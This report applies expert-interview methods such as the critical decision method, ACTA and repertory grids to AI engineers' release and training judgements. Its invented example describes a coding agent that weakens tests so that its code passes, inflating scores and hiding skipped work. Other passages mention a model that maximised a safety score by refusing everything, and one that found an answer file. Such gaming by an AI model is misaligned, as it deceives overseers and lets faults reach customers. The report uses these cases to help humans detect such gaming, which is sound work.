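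In another of their cases, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet, had no idea what was going on, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer put his decision down to a "sixth sense". The researchers connected the observations he had given them and thought he had reacted to a mismatch. A fire that hot should have been noisy, and one that close should have responded to the water.

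### Choosing the experts and the incident

Picking the right people to interview is hard. Klein and MacGregor warn that the most experienced staff are often too busy, so organisations tend to offer junior staff instead. Some of the best performers dislike talking about their work. Organisations also tend to equate expertise with rank or years of service, which are imperfect guides to performance. Klein and MacGregor suggest that one person is more expert than another if she is sensitive to every causal factor the other knows about and can appreciate further ones as well. Experts often work out this ranking among themselves when they compare notes, though they may be unwilling to contradict each other in front of an outsider. An AI company could learn the ranking by asking several engineers separately whom they would want beside them if a training run started to behave strangely.

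The incident should fall between routine and completely new. Experts can say little about routine work because it has become automatic. In a completely new situation the expert is a novice, so the interview would reveal general reasoning ability rather than expertise. Between these extremes are incidents that went well only because someone experienced was there. Klein and MacGregor argue that these incidents stretch expertise "far enough to become visible".

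They prefer incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people remembered vivid ones quite well after a year or more. Researchers have separately tested how far such memories can be trusted. They also look for errors, because a mistake shows how somebody was using what they knew. Drama is a less reliable guide to which incidents are useful. The fire officers remembered search-and-rescue operations vividly, but the decisions in them tended to be less interesting.

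The choice of incident largely determines what the interviews can find. In the fire study, only 5 of the 32 incidents involved a disappointing outcome. If engineers at an AI company likewise describe mostly the times when their unease proved right, the interviews will have the same bias as famous cases like Challenger. It would be sensible to also ask each engineer about a time when they delayed something and found nothing wrong.

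### The interview

An interview in the fire study lasted about two hours. After a short introduction and some questions about the officer's career, it had four stages:

1. The expert tells the whole story, from the first alarm to the end, with as few interruptions as possible. This lets the expert's own emphasis come through, and Klein and MacGregor found that it made the interviewer seem a listener and not an interrogator.
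2. The interviewer and the expert build a timeline of events, actions and the information available at each moment. The order of events matters more than clock times, and records can settle some of the details. Going over the incident again from a different angle also brings back things the expert left out, as it does with eyewitnesses to crimes. Klein and MacGregor almost always had the expert draw a map as well.
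3. The interviewer marks the decision points. Some are choices the expert remembers making. Others are moments when a different person, perhaps a less experienced one, might have acted differently.
4. The interviewer works through the timeline again with the probes, asking first how the expert's reading of the situation changed and then about each decision point.

A single interviewer had trouble listening, building the timeline and asking the probes all at once, so the researchers usually sent two and taped the conversation.

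### The probes

A probe is a prepared question meant to bring out one kind of knowledge. Klein and MacGregor list eight types. The questions in the table are examples that interviewers adapt to the work they are studying.

| Probe | Example question | Knowledge it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What were you seeing and hearing at that point? | Signals the expert can tell apart, such as colours of smoke |
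| Causal factors | What was driving the situation? | How the expert thinks the system works |
| Goal shifts | Did your aim change, and when? | Moments when the expert's reading of the situation changed |
| Options | What else could you, or somebody else, have done? | Available actions, and reasons against them |
| Analogues | Did it remind you of an earlier case? | Past incidents that shaped what the expert expected |
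| Errors | Where did you misread the situation or choose badly? | Almost every kind, since a mistake can begin anywhere |
| Hypotheticals | What would have happened if you had not acted? | Expectations, and the purpose of the action |
| Desired data | What did you want to know and could not find out? | Information that would have helped |

The guide for the fire study also includes a question about how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes are most likely. It is one of the most useful, because experts who cannot describe their own skill can often describe what someone without it would do. Other questions cover how confident the officer was in each piece of information and what training or experience the decision required. Klein and MacGregor also follow up any mention of a mental picture, since experts in almost all their studies tested actions by imagining them.

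Interviewers do not ask every probe at every decision point. Klein and MacGregor varied the method between settings, choosing probes according to the time available and what the sponsor needed. This flexibility is convenient, but it makes results hard to compare across studies.

### What the interviewer makes from the answers

For this report, the most useful product is the critical cue inventory, a list of the cues the expert used, each with the context that gives it meaning. A good entry is specific. Under standard firefighting guidance, a commander must be able to tell when water is reaching the heart of a fire. One commander in the study explained that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it had not changed after about 30 seconds, he began to worry that he did not know where the fire was. Klein and MacGregor compiled an inventory of the signs paramedics use to recognise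 heart attacks, including signs that come before the standard symptoms, which became the basis for a training video.

A situation assessment record shows how the expert's understanding changed during the incident. It lists the initial cues and goals, the decisions that depended on them, and then each later change, which is called an elaboration if it made the existing goals more specific and a shift if it replaced them. At one laundry-chute fire, the commander first planned to put the fire out from above. Then he saw smoke coming from under the roof, realised that the fire had reached the fourth floor, and switched to getting people out. This shift made the front staircase, which had hardly mattered before, the most important part of the building.

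A decision point analysis classifies each decision by how the expert reached it, for example by recognition or comparison, and by how long it took. Klein and MacGregor consider this useful mainly for basic research. They find that managers often prefer the plain story of an incident to any table, and that stories can be persuasive. One sponsor was considering an expert system, a computer program meant to reproduce its data analysts' judgement, but dropped the project after reading brief case studies of how the analysts worked.

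### An invented example: delaying a model update

This example is invented. Ruth runs the release tests for a coding agent, a model that writes and repairs customers' software. The company's release policy requires an update to solve at least as many standard tasks as the old version and pass a set of safety tests. One update did both, but Ruth persuaded the company to delay it by a week. In her first, uninterrupted account, she says she "had a bad feeling about the numbers". The interviewer then builds a timeline with her.

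| Time | Event | What Ruth knew |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The test results arrive | Success rate up from 61% to 66%, so the update meets the policy |
| Monday, 10:20 | She opens the results by difficulty | Hard tasks, about 40% of the set, are up 12 points, and the rest are flat |
| Monday, 11:00 | Decision point 1: she reads 30 records of hard tasks before signing the release form | She has no evidence of a fault |
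| Monday, 15:00 | She finishes reading | In 4 of the 30, the agent weakened a test so that its code would pass |
| Tuesday, 09:30 | Decision point 2: she asks the release meeting for a delay | A manager has proposed releasing the update to 5% of customers instead |
| Thursday | A colleague finishes a larger count | The new version weakens tests in 11% of hard tasks, the old one in 1% |
| Next Tuesday | The company releases a corrected version | Most of the original gain was false |

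Ruth never described the first decision point as a decision. She said she "had a look at some transcripts", as if anyone would have. The interviewer marks it as a decision point because a colleague could have signed the form at 10:05 without breaking any rule. Ruth's answers to the probes follow.

| Decision point | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What was on your screen just before you opened the records? | The hard tasks had gone up and the medium ones hadn't moved. |
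| 1 | What usually makes the score rise? | The model gets better all round, so the medium tasks move first. |
| 1 | Did it remind you of an earlier update? | One last year that had found the file with the answers in it. |
| 1 | What would somebody in their first year have done? | Signed it. The total was up. |
| 2 | What were you trying to do on Monday, and what by Tuesday? | Get it out on time. Then find out whether the gain was real. |
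| 2 | Suppose you had released it to 5% of customers. What would you have seen by Friday? | Happy customers. All their tests would have been passing. |
| 2 | What did you want to know at the meeting? | How often the old version did the same thing. |
| 2 | What did you miss? | It was finishing hard tasks in half the usual steps. That was on the dashboard all along. |

Ruth's answer about the 5% release is probably the most valuable. When asked what she would have seen, she explains that customers would have liked the faulty version, which was also the problem with OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o. If the interviewer had asked why she opposed the partial release, she might have said only that it felt risky.

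Near the end, Ruth adds that she felt uneasy even before she opened the results broken down by difficulty. The interviewer asks what she had been looking at. She finds two records she had skimmed that morning and says that the agent's closing summaries "read too pleased", but cannot explain what she means. The finished inventory has four entries.

| Cue | Normal pattern | What it may mean | Status |
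|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hard tasks improve | Medium tasks improve first | The agent has found a shortcut | Used on the day |
| The agent edits test files | Rare, and mentioned in its summary | The score counts weakened tests | Used on the day |
| Hard tasks take half the usual steps | Hard tasks take the most steps | The agent is skipping work | Noticed only afterwards |
| Closing summaries "read too pleased" | Ruth cannot say | Unknown | Unexplained, with two examples on file |

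The last column, added to Klein and MacGregor's format, separates the cues Ruth acted on from those she worked out after she knew the answer.

To build a list of high-consequence decisions, the interviewer would need to add a question at each decision point, such as "if you had gone ahead and been wrong, who would have found out, and when?", because the standard probes do not directly cover how bad a mistake would have been. At the first decision point, Ruth might answer that customers would have found out months later, when faults that their weakened tests had let through reached their own users. That harm is serious and unlikely to be noticed early. The interviewer would therefore add "accepting a better test score without checking where the improvement came from" to the list, although the release policy does not include it.

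### Use with engineers and programmers

The method seems to work with figures and text on a screen, which were Ruth's cues, as well as with the smoke, heat and noise that are a fire commander's. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) list structural engineers, design engineers and computer programmers among the people interviewed with it. A Bell Labs study, *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, used it with programmers expert at debugging complex computer systems, and also critiqued it. Debugging suits the method well because each hard fault is a separate incident with a beginning, some false leads and usually a clear answer at the end.

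Interviewers need to adapt the probes to the work. In a study of staff who ran management information systems, Klein and MacGregor left out questions about perception and asked mainly about concepts and what made a case typical. They did ask about perceptual cues when interviewing specialists who judged how well structures would survive blast waves, because those experts read traces of recorded data. An engineer watching a training curve does something similar, so it would help to have the actual curve available during the interview.

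Perhaps more importantly, AI engineers have fewer past cases to draw on than fire commanders do. An officer with 23 years' service has seen hundreds of house fires, which have merged into a general sense of what such fires are like. Klein and colleagues probed for cases where an officer had relied on one particular earlier incident, and found only three. They expected less experienced people to rely on single cases more. Few people have overseen more than a handful of the largest training runs, and the models keep changing, so even a senior engineer may be reasoning from one or two memorable failures. The question about analogues therefore deserves more time with AI engineers than it got with fire commanders. If five engineers all cite the same failed run, their answers count as one piece of evidence.

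### Decisions that take weeks and involve committees

A decision to start a large training run may take weeks and involve a dozen people. The fire study includes one case a little like this. An oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the fire took a week to contain. Fire companies from six small towns responded, and at first nobody was clearly in charge. They argued fiercely over what to do, took the third day off to plan, and succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had seen such fires before. They made more than half of their decisions by conscious deliberation, nearly always as a group.

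The local chiefs' deliberation doesn't show that slow group decisions need a different method. None of the chiefs had ever faced a fire like it, and the researchers describe them as reduced to the level of novices, so inexperience could explain the deliberation just as well as the time available or the group setting. The design engineers had both time and experience, and they still relied on recognition in most of their difficult decisions. A committee member may likewise recognise the answer within minutes and then spend weeks assembling the case for it.

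Slow decisions even have some advantages for the interviewer. Klein and MacGregor found cues easier to obtain when people had been under less time pressure and had been able to deliberate. A slow decision also leaves messages, drafts and minutes that the interviewer can use to check the timeline. It is probably best to show these to the expert only after the uninterrupted account, because otherwise the expert will just narrate the minutes.

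The interviewer should speak to several people separately. In the fire study, two officers of different rank each gave their own account of the same fire. The definition of a decision point also has to be broader. In a committee, the important moment may be when somebody left an option out of a briefing paper, days before the vote. The probes could change as follows.

| Original probe | Version for a slow committee decision |
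|---|---|
| What were you seeing and hearing? | What had you seen for yourself by that date, and what had somebody summarised for you? |
| What other options did you consider? | Which options disappeared before the meeting, and who dropped them? |
| What was your aim? | What did each group in the room want, and did that change? |
| How long did the decision take? | When did you personally make up your mind? |
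| What would a less experienced person have done? | What would the committee have decided if you had been away? |
| What did you want to know? | What did you know and not mention? |

This version loses a good deal. Committee members often work from a summary, so the person who saw the original cue may not have been in the room. The interviewer has to trace the summary back to whoever wrote it, and then perhaps to the tester that person spoke to. The account also no longer has a single point of view, and the interviewer must decide what to do when two honest people disagree about when an option was ruled out.

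The reasons people give become less trustworthy too. According to Klein and colleagues, people are more likely to compare options analytically when the data are abstract, when different groups are in dispute, and when they must justify the choice. A major release decision usually meets all three conditions. People who have had to justify a decision have rehearsed their reasons more than a fire commander has, and those reasons may not be why they made it. In a chapter of the same book, Raanan Lipshitz notes that people may structure a problem neatly only after making the decision, in order to justify it. Finally, the evidence for the recognition-primed model concerns individuals, so it gives little guidance on whether and how one member's recognition becomes a group's decision.

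### Where the method is weak

The method is least effective at eliciting the knowledge it was designed to reach. Klein and MacGregor found the cues behind recognition-based decisions "particularly difficult" to obtain because they are less accessible to consciousness. They add that virtually every other elicitation method has the same problem. Some cues are also hard to describe even when the expert knows exactly what they are. One commander judged a factory roof unsafe because it felt spongy underfoot. All roofs can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, and the researchers concluded that people learn the difference only by walking on both kinds. "Read too pleased" may be a cue like that or may not be a real cue at all, and the interview alone is not enough to tell.

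Much of the analysis is also the interviewer's inference, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge about the decision points. Officers often could not name any alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. This was reasonable, but it makes the number of decision points in an incident depend partly on the interviewer's imagination. A count such as "engineers make five high-consequence decisions per release" would mean very little if it came from interviews like these.

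The researchers treat introspection as an indirect measure with its own biases, useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. In the fire study, they did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview the same way, though later studies tested this. They also admit that their estimates of decision time covered only how long the officer took to choose an action, not how long he or she spent making sense of the situation, which was often the more important part.

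People tend to offer recent and vivid incidents because those come to mind first. A list of cues also tends to look more complete than it is. Klein and MacGregor cite research in which people given a framework to help them remember the parts of a problem were poor at judging how much it left out. A safety team with a list of forty cues might make the same mistake and stop looking for more.

The work is also slow. Each incident in the fire study took three to seven hours to code, on top of a two-hour interview that usually needed two interviewers. For 32 incidents, the coding alone comes to between 96 and 224 hours. An AI company could easily staff that, but its most experienced engineers may not agree to two-hour interviews in the weeks around a major release, when the incidents are freshest.

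## Shorter interviews, thinking aloud and simulated decisions

In the 1990s the US Navy wanted its training courses to include more of what experienced sailors knew, but its course designers had little time, and the critical decision method takes long practice to learn. Laura Militello, a researcher at Gary Klein's company, led a project to develop an easier method. Militello and Hutton's *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (1998) introduced it to a wider audience. ACTA consists of three short interviews and a table that combines their results. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, explains that the interviews do not have to follow a fixed order and that each can be used alone.

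### The parts of ACTA

The first interview produces a task diagram. The interviewer asks an expert to break a job into three to six steps, draws them on a whiteboard, and circles the ones the expert says need difficult thinking. This takes about 20 minutes and shows where to spend the rest of the time. Ruth, the invented release tester, might list running the tests, reading the scores, sampling transcripts, talking to the testers and signing the form. If she said that reading the scores and sampling transcripts were the difficult steps, the interviewer would circle those two.

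Experts circle the steps on the diagram that they find hard, so the diagram can miss high-consequence decisions that are easy to make. Approving a cut in the monitoring of AI agents may take no thought, so an engineer would leave it uncircled and the later interviews would skip it. An interviewer could fix this by also asking which step would be worst to get wrong.

The interviewer then uses the knowledge audit to explore a circled step. Interviewers new to the critical decision method often struggle to find one rich incident, so Militello's team had them ask for several short examples instead. Each probe concerns one way experts differ from novices. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find the situation hard. The questions below are shortened, and the answers are invented.

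| Probe | Question | Possible answer from an AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | When did you walk in halfway and know how things had got there? | The curve had the shape you get after restarting from a bad checkpoint. |
| Big picture | What do you have to keep track of? | Who has changed the data since the last run. |
| Noticing | What jumped out at you that others missed? | Every reply had started ending with a question. |
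| Job smarts | How do you get more done with less? | I read the longest transcripts first. |
| Improvising | When did you depart from the usual way? | I gave the model my own broken code to mend. |
| Self-monitoring | When did you have to change how you were working? | After forty transcripts I was approving everything. |
| Anomalies | When did you know something was amiss? | A hard test got easier overnight. |
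| Equipment | When did the instruments say one thing and your judgement another? | The safety score was perfect because the model refused every question. |

ACTA makes the last two probes optional. The equipment probe should probably be compulsory in AI development, since the judgement of OpenAI's testers conflicted with its evaluation results in this way over GPT-4o.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario and then lists its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what seems to be going on, what information suggests that, and what mistakes an inexperienced person would make. Giving several experts the same scenario shows where their interpretations differ. The scenario can be a page of text. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, were surprised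 to find that realism mattered little as long as the scenario was challenging. Writing a good scenario is difficult, and they recommend adapting an existing training exercise. Commoncog's practitioner's guide, *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge*, calls writing the scenario the trickiest part of the method.

Finally, the interviewer combines several experts' answers in a cognitive demands table. In the table below, the first two rows come from interviews with fire commanders. The others come from *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (2018), which describes how Gore, Banks and McDowall taught 25 professionals at a petroleum additives company to interview one another. Those rows concern the first trial of a new additive in a working plant.

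| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search after an explosion | Training for most incidents says to start at the source | Starting at the source | Start where people are likely to be; check the safety sheets for chemicals |
| Finding victims in a fire | The firefighter's own breathing hides other sounds | Mistaking that breathing for a victim's | Both partners stop, hold their breath and listen |
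| Planning a plant trial | People worry about "planning for failure" | Panicking at a surprise | Agree "what if" cases in advance; take more samples than needed |
| Judging how the trial is going | Staff spend too long in the control room | Looking at the numbers and not the samples | Leave the control room; be there for the commissioning tests |

The last row would transfer easily to AI development, with transcripts in place of samples. The finished table leaves out how each situation unfolded, so a reader learns that a cue matters but not when it appeared during an incident.

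### Testing ACTA with graduate students

Militello, Hutton and colleagues tested the method on 23 psychology graduate students who knew nothing about the work they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare specialists, who judge which of the signals a ship picks up come from a threat. Every student attended a two-hour introduction. Eleven of the 23 then took a six-hour ACTA workshop, while the other twelve prepared interviews however they thought best.

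Each student led one interview, observed another, and then had four hours to fill in a cognitive demands table, write at least ten learning objectives and revise a training manual. Experienced instructors and practitioners rated the content. The figures are for the students who used ACTA.

| Measure | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries that concerned thinking, not plain facts or actions | 92% | 94% |
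| Table content that only experienced staff would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives that were accurate | 92% | 54% |
| Manual changes that were accurate | 89% | 65% |

Accuracy was much lower in electronic warfare, apparently because the students got the terminology wrong, though the raters could often tell what a student had meant. Someone interviewing AI engineers would need to learn the vocabulary first or have an engineer check the notes.

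The researchers were surprised to find few differences between the two groups. The ACTA students felt more confident about leading an interview (4.2 out of 5, against 3.3), but the instructors also rated the work of the students who had made up their own questions highly. With groups this small, only a very large effect would have shown up. The second group had also seen the cognitive demands table during the introduction, and some may have used it to plan their questions. Beginners can evidently elicit expert knowledge in a three-hour interview, but the study gives little reason to credit ACTA's questions for that. Militello's 2026 summary of the study omits this comparison.

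The students' tables were also hard to compare, which matters for anyone who wants a list at the end. The researchers tried to count how many entries different tables had in common, but gave up because nobody could reliably say whether one student's "look of the smoke" matched another's "color and movement of smoke". An informal reading suggested that most students had not found the same things. Each had heard only two experts, while the researchers recommend three to five.

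Two electronic warfare instructors agreed on the importance of only 34% of the manual changes, because they had served on different kinds of ship and taught different courses. Pre-training engineers and post-training engineers might similarly disagree about which decisions matter, without either group being wrong.

Militello, Hutton and colleagues suspect that ACTA produces more superficial results than the critical decision method, but they had no way to measure the difference.

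Gore and colleagues also found a social problem. In some pairs the expert gave one-word and at times condescending answers, which the participants attributed to a difference in seniority. The expert still felt that the information had been "robust". Gore and colleagues suggest pairing people who do not usually work together, since close colleagues tend to skip questions whose answers seem obvious. Interviews that went well brought up cues that surprised the engineers themselves. Several had noticed odd smells in the morning and adjusted the process before the batch was ruined.

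### Senior and junior software engineers

*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) used ACTA to find out what senior software engineers know that juniors do not. The study had 20 participants. Five seniors, with 5 to 13 years' experience, each spent 20 minutes in a general interview and 40 minutes on ACTA, in which they broke down the task of either debugging or building a new feature. They also said where relying on AI would be most dangerous.

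| Experience and task | Hardest judgement | Where relying on AI seemed most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years, debugging | Understanding the rare ways in which a service fails | Noticing unusual behaviour |
| 12 years, new feature | Seeing what could go wrong across the whole system | Understanding the system as a whole |
| 5 years, new feature | Seeing how parts depend on one another; building the measurements first | The first version, where AI may produce quick, brittle fixes |
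| 13 years, new feature | Documenting changes so that others can follow them | Letting AI take over the engineer's own understanding |
| 13 years, debugging | Knowing which causes to rule out | Recognising what the problem is |

These answers identify kinds of judgement but contain hardly any cues. One of the seniors said of badly planned projects that "you can kind of tell when it feels off". An interviewer using the critical decision method would have asked which project, and what was on the screen. Forty minutes is short for all of ACTA, given that the graduate students had three-hour slots. The researchers mainly wanted material for a realistic exercise.

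To choose the exercise, the researchers removed company details from the problems the five seniors had described, merged similar ones, and asked the seniors to rate and comment on them. The chosen problem was a web application that froze without showing an error message. Four seniors gave it a 4 and one gave it a 5 for how well it demonstrated tacit knowledge. The researchers built a version with three separate bugs.

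Ten junior engineers, with a year's experience at most, then had 30 minutes to repair it using Cursor, an AI coding tool. Five fixed all three bugs, the fastest in 13 minutes. Three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none. Feng and colleagues had chosen the problem partly because they thought AI could not easily replicate the intuition it required. Either the tool supplied some of that intuition or the problem needed less of it than the seniors believed. It is hard to tell which, because no seniors attempted the same repair. Afterwards, half of the juniors rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5, so some of them had fixed code they did not understand well.

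Coding tools have improved a great deal since these sessions. If engineers' views on which judgements need an expert depend on their tools, a company would need to repeat such interviews every year or so.

### Thinking aloud

All of ACTA except the simulation relies on the expert's memory. In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing the task. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out the standard procedure in *Protocol Analysis* (1984). According to *BC Protocol* (2026), builders of expert systems used think-aloud sessions to turn specialists' reasoning into if-then rules.

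The expert first practises on something simple, such as multiplying two numbers. During the real task, the observer says nothing except "keep talking" when the expert goes quiet, and does not ask the expert to explain their thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can voice a thought they are already having without changing it much, whereas explaining themselves makes them think differently. Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 analysis of 94 studies supported this. Thinking aloud slowed people down but did not reliably change how well they performed, while asking them for explanations tended to improve their performance.

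An engineer thinks aloud while doing real work, such as spending an hour reading the morning's test results, and her screen is recorded. The transcript shows what she attended to and in what order, including false leads that she would have left out of a tidy account a week later.

The method misses whatever the expert recognises too quickly to put into words. Ruth might look at one of the agent's summaries, say "hm, no", and scroll on. Playing back the recording straight afterwards and asking what she had noticed would help, though she would again be relying on memory, if only from an hour earlier. The method is also useless for a decision that takes three weeks of meetings.

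Feng and colleagues wanted their juniors to work naturally, so they did not ask them to think aloud. They had five other seniors review records of the juniors' code and instructions to the AI tool. Engineers who work with AI agents now produce such records all day without extra effort. These records show what the engineers asked for, but not what they noticed and dismissed.

### The repertory grid

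Some people cannot describe what they look for but can easily compare two cases. The psychologist George Kelly developed the repertory grid in the 1950s to bring out the distinctions people use to understand those around them, and it works just as well with decisions.

The interviewer writes five to ten real decisions on cards, shows the engineer three at a time, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The engineer might say that somebody would notice a mistake in two of them but not in the third. Her answer gives the two ends of a scale in her own words. After several rounds, she rates every decision on every scale. In this invented grid, the scales run from 1 to 5.

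| Decision | Somebody would notice a mistake (1) – nobody would (5) | A committee decides (1) – one person just does it (5) | I would sleep well (1) – I would lie awake (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a pre-training run | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Change the reward signal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduce the monitoring of agents | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Make a small update to a released model | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Buy more chip time | 1 | 2 | 1 |

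To see which scales go together, the interviewer adds up the differences between two columns. Between "nobody would notice" and "lie awake", the differences are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, a total of 2 out of a possible 20. Between "one person just does it" and "lie awake", they total 7. This engineer's worry is much more closely related to the chance that a mistake stays hidden than to how formally the company decides, which she may not have realised. With only five decisions, the pattern could be a coincidence, so the interviewer should show her the result and ask whether it seems right.

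The grid is attractive for a list of high-consequence decisions because it ranks them and shows what the ranking depends on. But the results depend entirely on which cards the interviewer wrote, so the grid cannot reveal a decision that nobody thought of. It also misses cues that occurred only once and anything that depends on the order of events.

### Simulated decisions and ShadowBox

Incidents and past decisions are of little help with a situation that nobody has faced. ShadowBox, a training method that Klein developed from an idea by the New York fire officer Neil Hintze, uses written scenarios that stop at several points. At each stop, the participant ranks a short list of actions, goals or pieces of information to look for, and writes down the reasons. The participant then sees how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts considered that he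 or she missed. The experts answer in advance, so they do not have to be present.

Suppose a large training run has four days left, and scores on a coding test have jumped overnight. The options are to continue, to continue while somebody reads transcripts, to pause, or to go back to yesterday's checkpoint. Two experts and a new engineer rank the options identically, with reading the transcripts first, so only their reasons distinguish the experts from the novice. One expert explains that the jump came just after a change in the training tasks, so she knows which transcripts to read. The other wants to see whether the jump spreads to different tests, which would be impossible if the run were paused. The new engineer chose it because it seemed a sensible compromise.

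The exercise is useful for training because the novice lists what he overlooked, and for elicitation because the panel gives its reasons, particularly where the experts disagree. Once somebody has written the scenario, fifty engineers can each answer it in half an hour, all working from the same facts.

But the participants see only the cues that the writer put in. If none of the scenarios mentions the tone of a model's replies, even expert participants won't bring it up. A fixed list of options also hides what people would have done unprompted, so it makes sense to ask for their own answers before showing them the list. In ShadowBox, success means moving closer to the panel's answers. But nobody has had the feedback that would make a panel's judgement reliable on an unprecedented decision, such as how far to let AI agents direct their own research.

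### Interviews run by AI systems

An AI system could talk to two thousand engineers in an afternoon, while a company could not give each of them a two-hour interview. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or one of two people with some interview training. The interviews were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Both kinds used the same guide and were about the same length.

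The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview as human interviewers did and collected roughly 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the same experiment, attributes this mainly to the human interviewers taking much longer to write their questions. They would lose less time in a spoken interview. Answers to individual questions were 38% longer with human interviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

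More text does not necessarily mean more depth. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) analysed 343 interview transcripts and found that, of ten measures, relevance was the best predictor of a good answer. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, nearly all answers to both kinds of interviewer were relevant. Two raters also scored how specific the answers were, from 1 to 5, and found no difference. But the sample was so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to three quarters of a point, enough to separate a usable account of an incident from a vague one.

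The AI was a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current systems, which would probably do better. But the students were recounting their own experiences, which is much easier than describing tacit knowledge, and the human interviewers were not experts. *AInterviewer* concludes that the results are promising but by no means show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

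The main weakness of AI interviewers may be their choice of questions. According to *From Chat to Interview* (2026), AI systems left to chat freely about what people want from new software often ask generic questions early on and struggle to uncover unstated needs. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found an AI model's questions broadly comparable to those written by people, but at least one of the AI's questions missed something crucial that a specialist would have included.

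Researchers have responded by giving the AI less freedom. *MimiTalk* (2025) gave its interviewer an outline, examples and a description of what the researchers wanted to explore. Guven and colleagues fixed the main questions and let the AI write only the follow-ups. Their system still repeated itself on the first day, and in one interview it produced long irrelevant passages, so they discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. An AI company could similarly use the knowledge audit's eight probes as the fixed questions, then have a skilled person interview the few engineers whose answers were most interesting.

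Confidentiality is another reason for care. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers so that no outside company would see the answers. At an AI company, the engineers would also be describing the signs they use to catch a misbehaving model, so it would be wise to keep the transcripts away from the models they monitor and out of the training data for the next ones.

AI may also make some interviews unnecessary. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having a model infer experts' tacit knowledge from examples of what they did, without asking them to explain it.

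### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on whether the decision has already happened and how much of the engineers' time is available.

| Situation | Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past incident | Critical decision method | One difficult incident and about two hours | A timeline with decision points and cues | Cues the expert has forgotten or never put into words |
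| A live decision at one person's desk | Thinking aloud | A real task and a recording | What the expert attended to, in order | Instant recognition; anything settled in meetings |
| A decision not yet faced | Simulation interview or ShadowBox | A hard scenario and several experts | Readings, choices and reasons about identical facts | Cues the scenario's writer left out |
| Past decisions the expert can compare but not explain | Repertory grid | Five to ten decisions on cards | The expert's own scales, and a ranking | Decisions not on the cards; the order of events |
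| Little time with each expert | Task diagram and knowledge audit | One to two hours | Short examples with cues and common errors | How a situation unfolded; easy steps with severe consequences |
| Many staff and few interviewers | AI-run interview with fixed main questions | A tested guide and typed answers | Many comparable accounts | Follow-ups that only a specialist would think of |

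## Inferring an engineer's cues from rated cases

Interviews, think-aloud sessions and repertory grids all depend on what experts can put into words. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) describes a famous radiologist who was asked why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a secondary tumour. He replied, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors, which may have little to do with how they actually decide.

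In policy capturing, the expert rates many short case descriptions instead of explaining their judgement. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much each cue raises or lowers the ratings. "Policy" here means the expert's own way of weighing cues, not the company's written release policy.

### Eight cases and three cues

Suppose an engineer rates, from 0 to 100, how consequential the decision to release each of eight invented model updates would be. The descriptions differ only in whether the update is hard to reverse, whether it reaches the public, and whether testers object to it. These three yes-or-no cues give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, one for each update.

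| Case | Hard to reverse | Public exposure | Testers object | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 20 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 50 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 30 |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 40 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 60 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 70 |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 |

To find the weight of a cue, take the average rating of the four cases that have it and subtract the average of the four that do not. For "hard to reverse", the averages are (50 + 60 + 70 + 80) / 4 = 65 and (20 + 30 + 40 + 50) / 4 = 35, so the weight is 30. For public exposure it is 55 − 45 = 10, and for the testers' objections 60 − 40 = 20. The other two cues cancel out of each comparison because they are present equally often on both sides. Regression gives the same answer here, and it also works when the cases are less neatly balanced. The engineer's policy is therefore:

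rating = 20 + 30 × (hard to reverse) + 10 × (public exposure) + 20 × (testers object)

Each bracket is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose the engineer divides 100 points among the cues by importance, giving 50 to exposure, 30 to reversibility and 20 to the testers. Her ratings imply weights of about 17, 50 and 33. If she had followed her stated weights over the same range of ratings, case 3 (public, easy to reverse, no objections) and case 6 (internal, hard to reverse, testers object) would both have scored 50, but she rated them 30 and 70.

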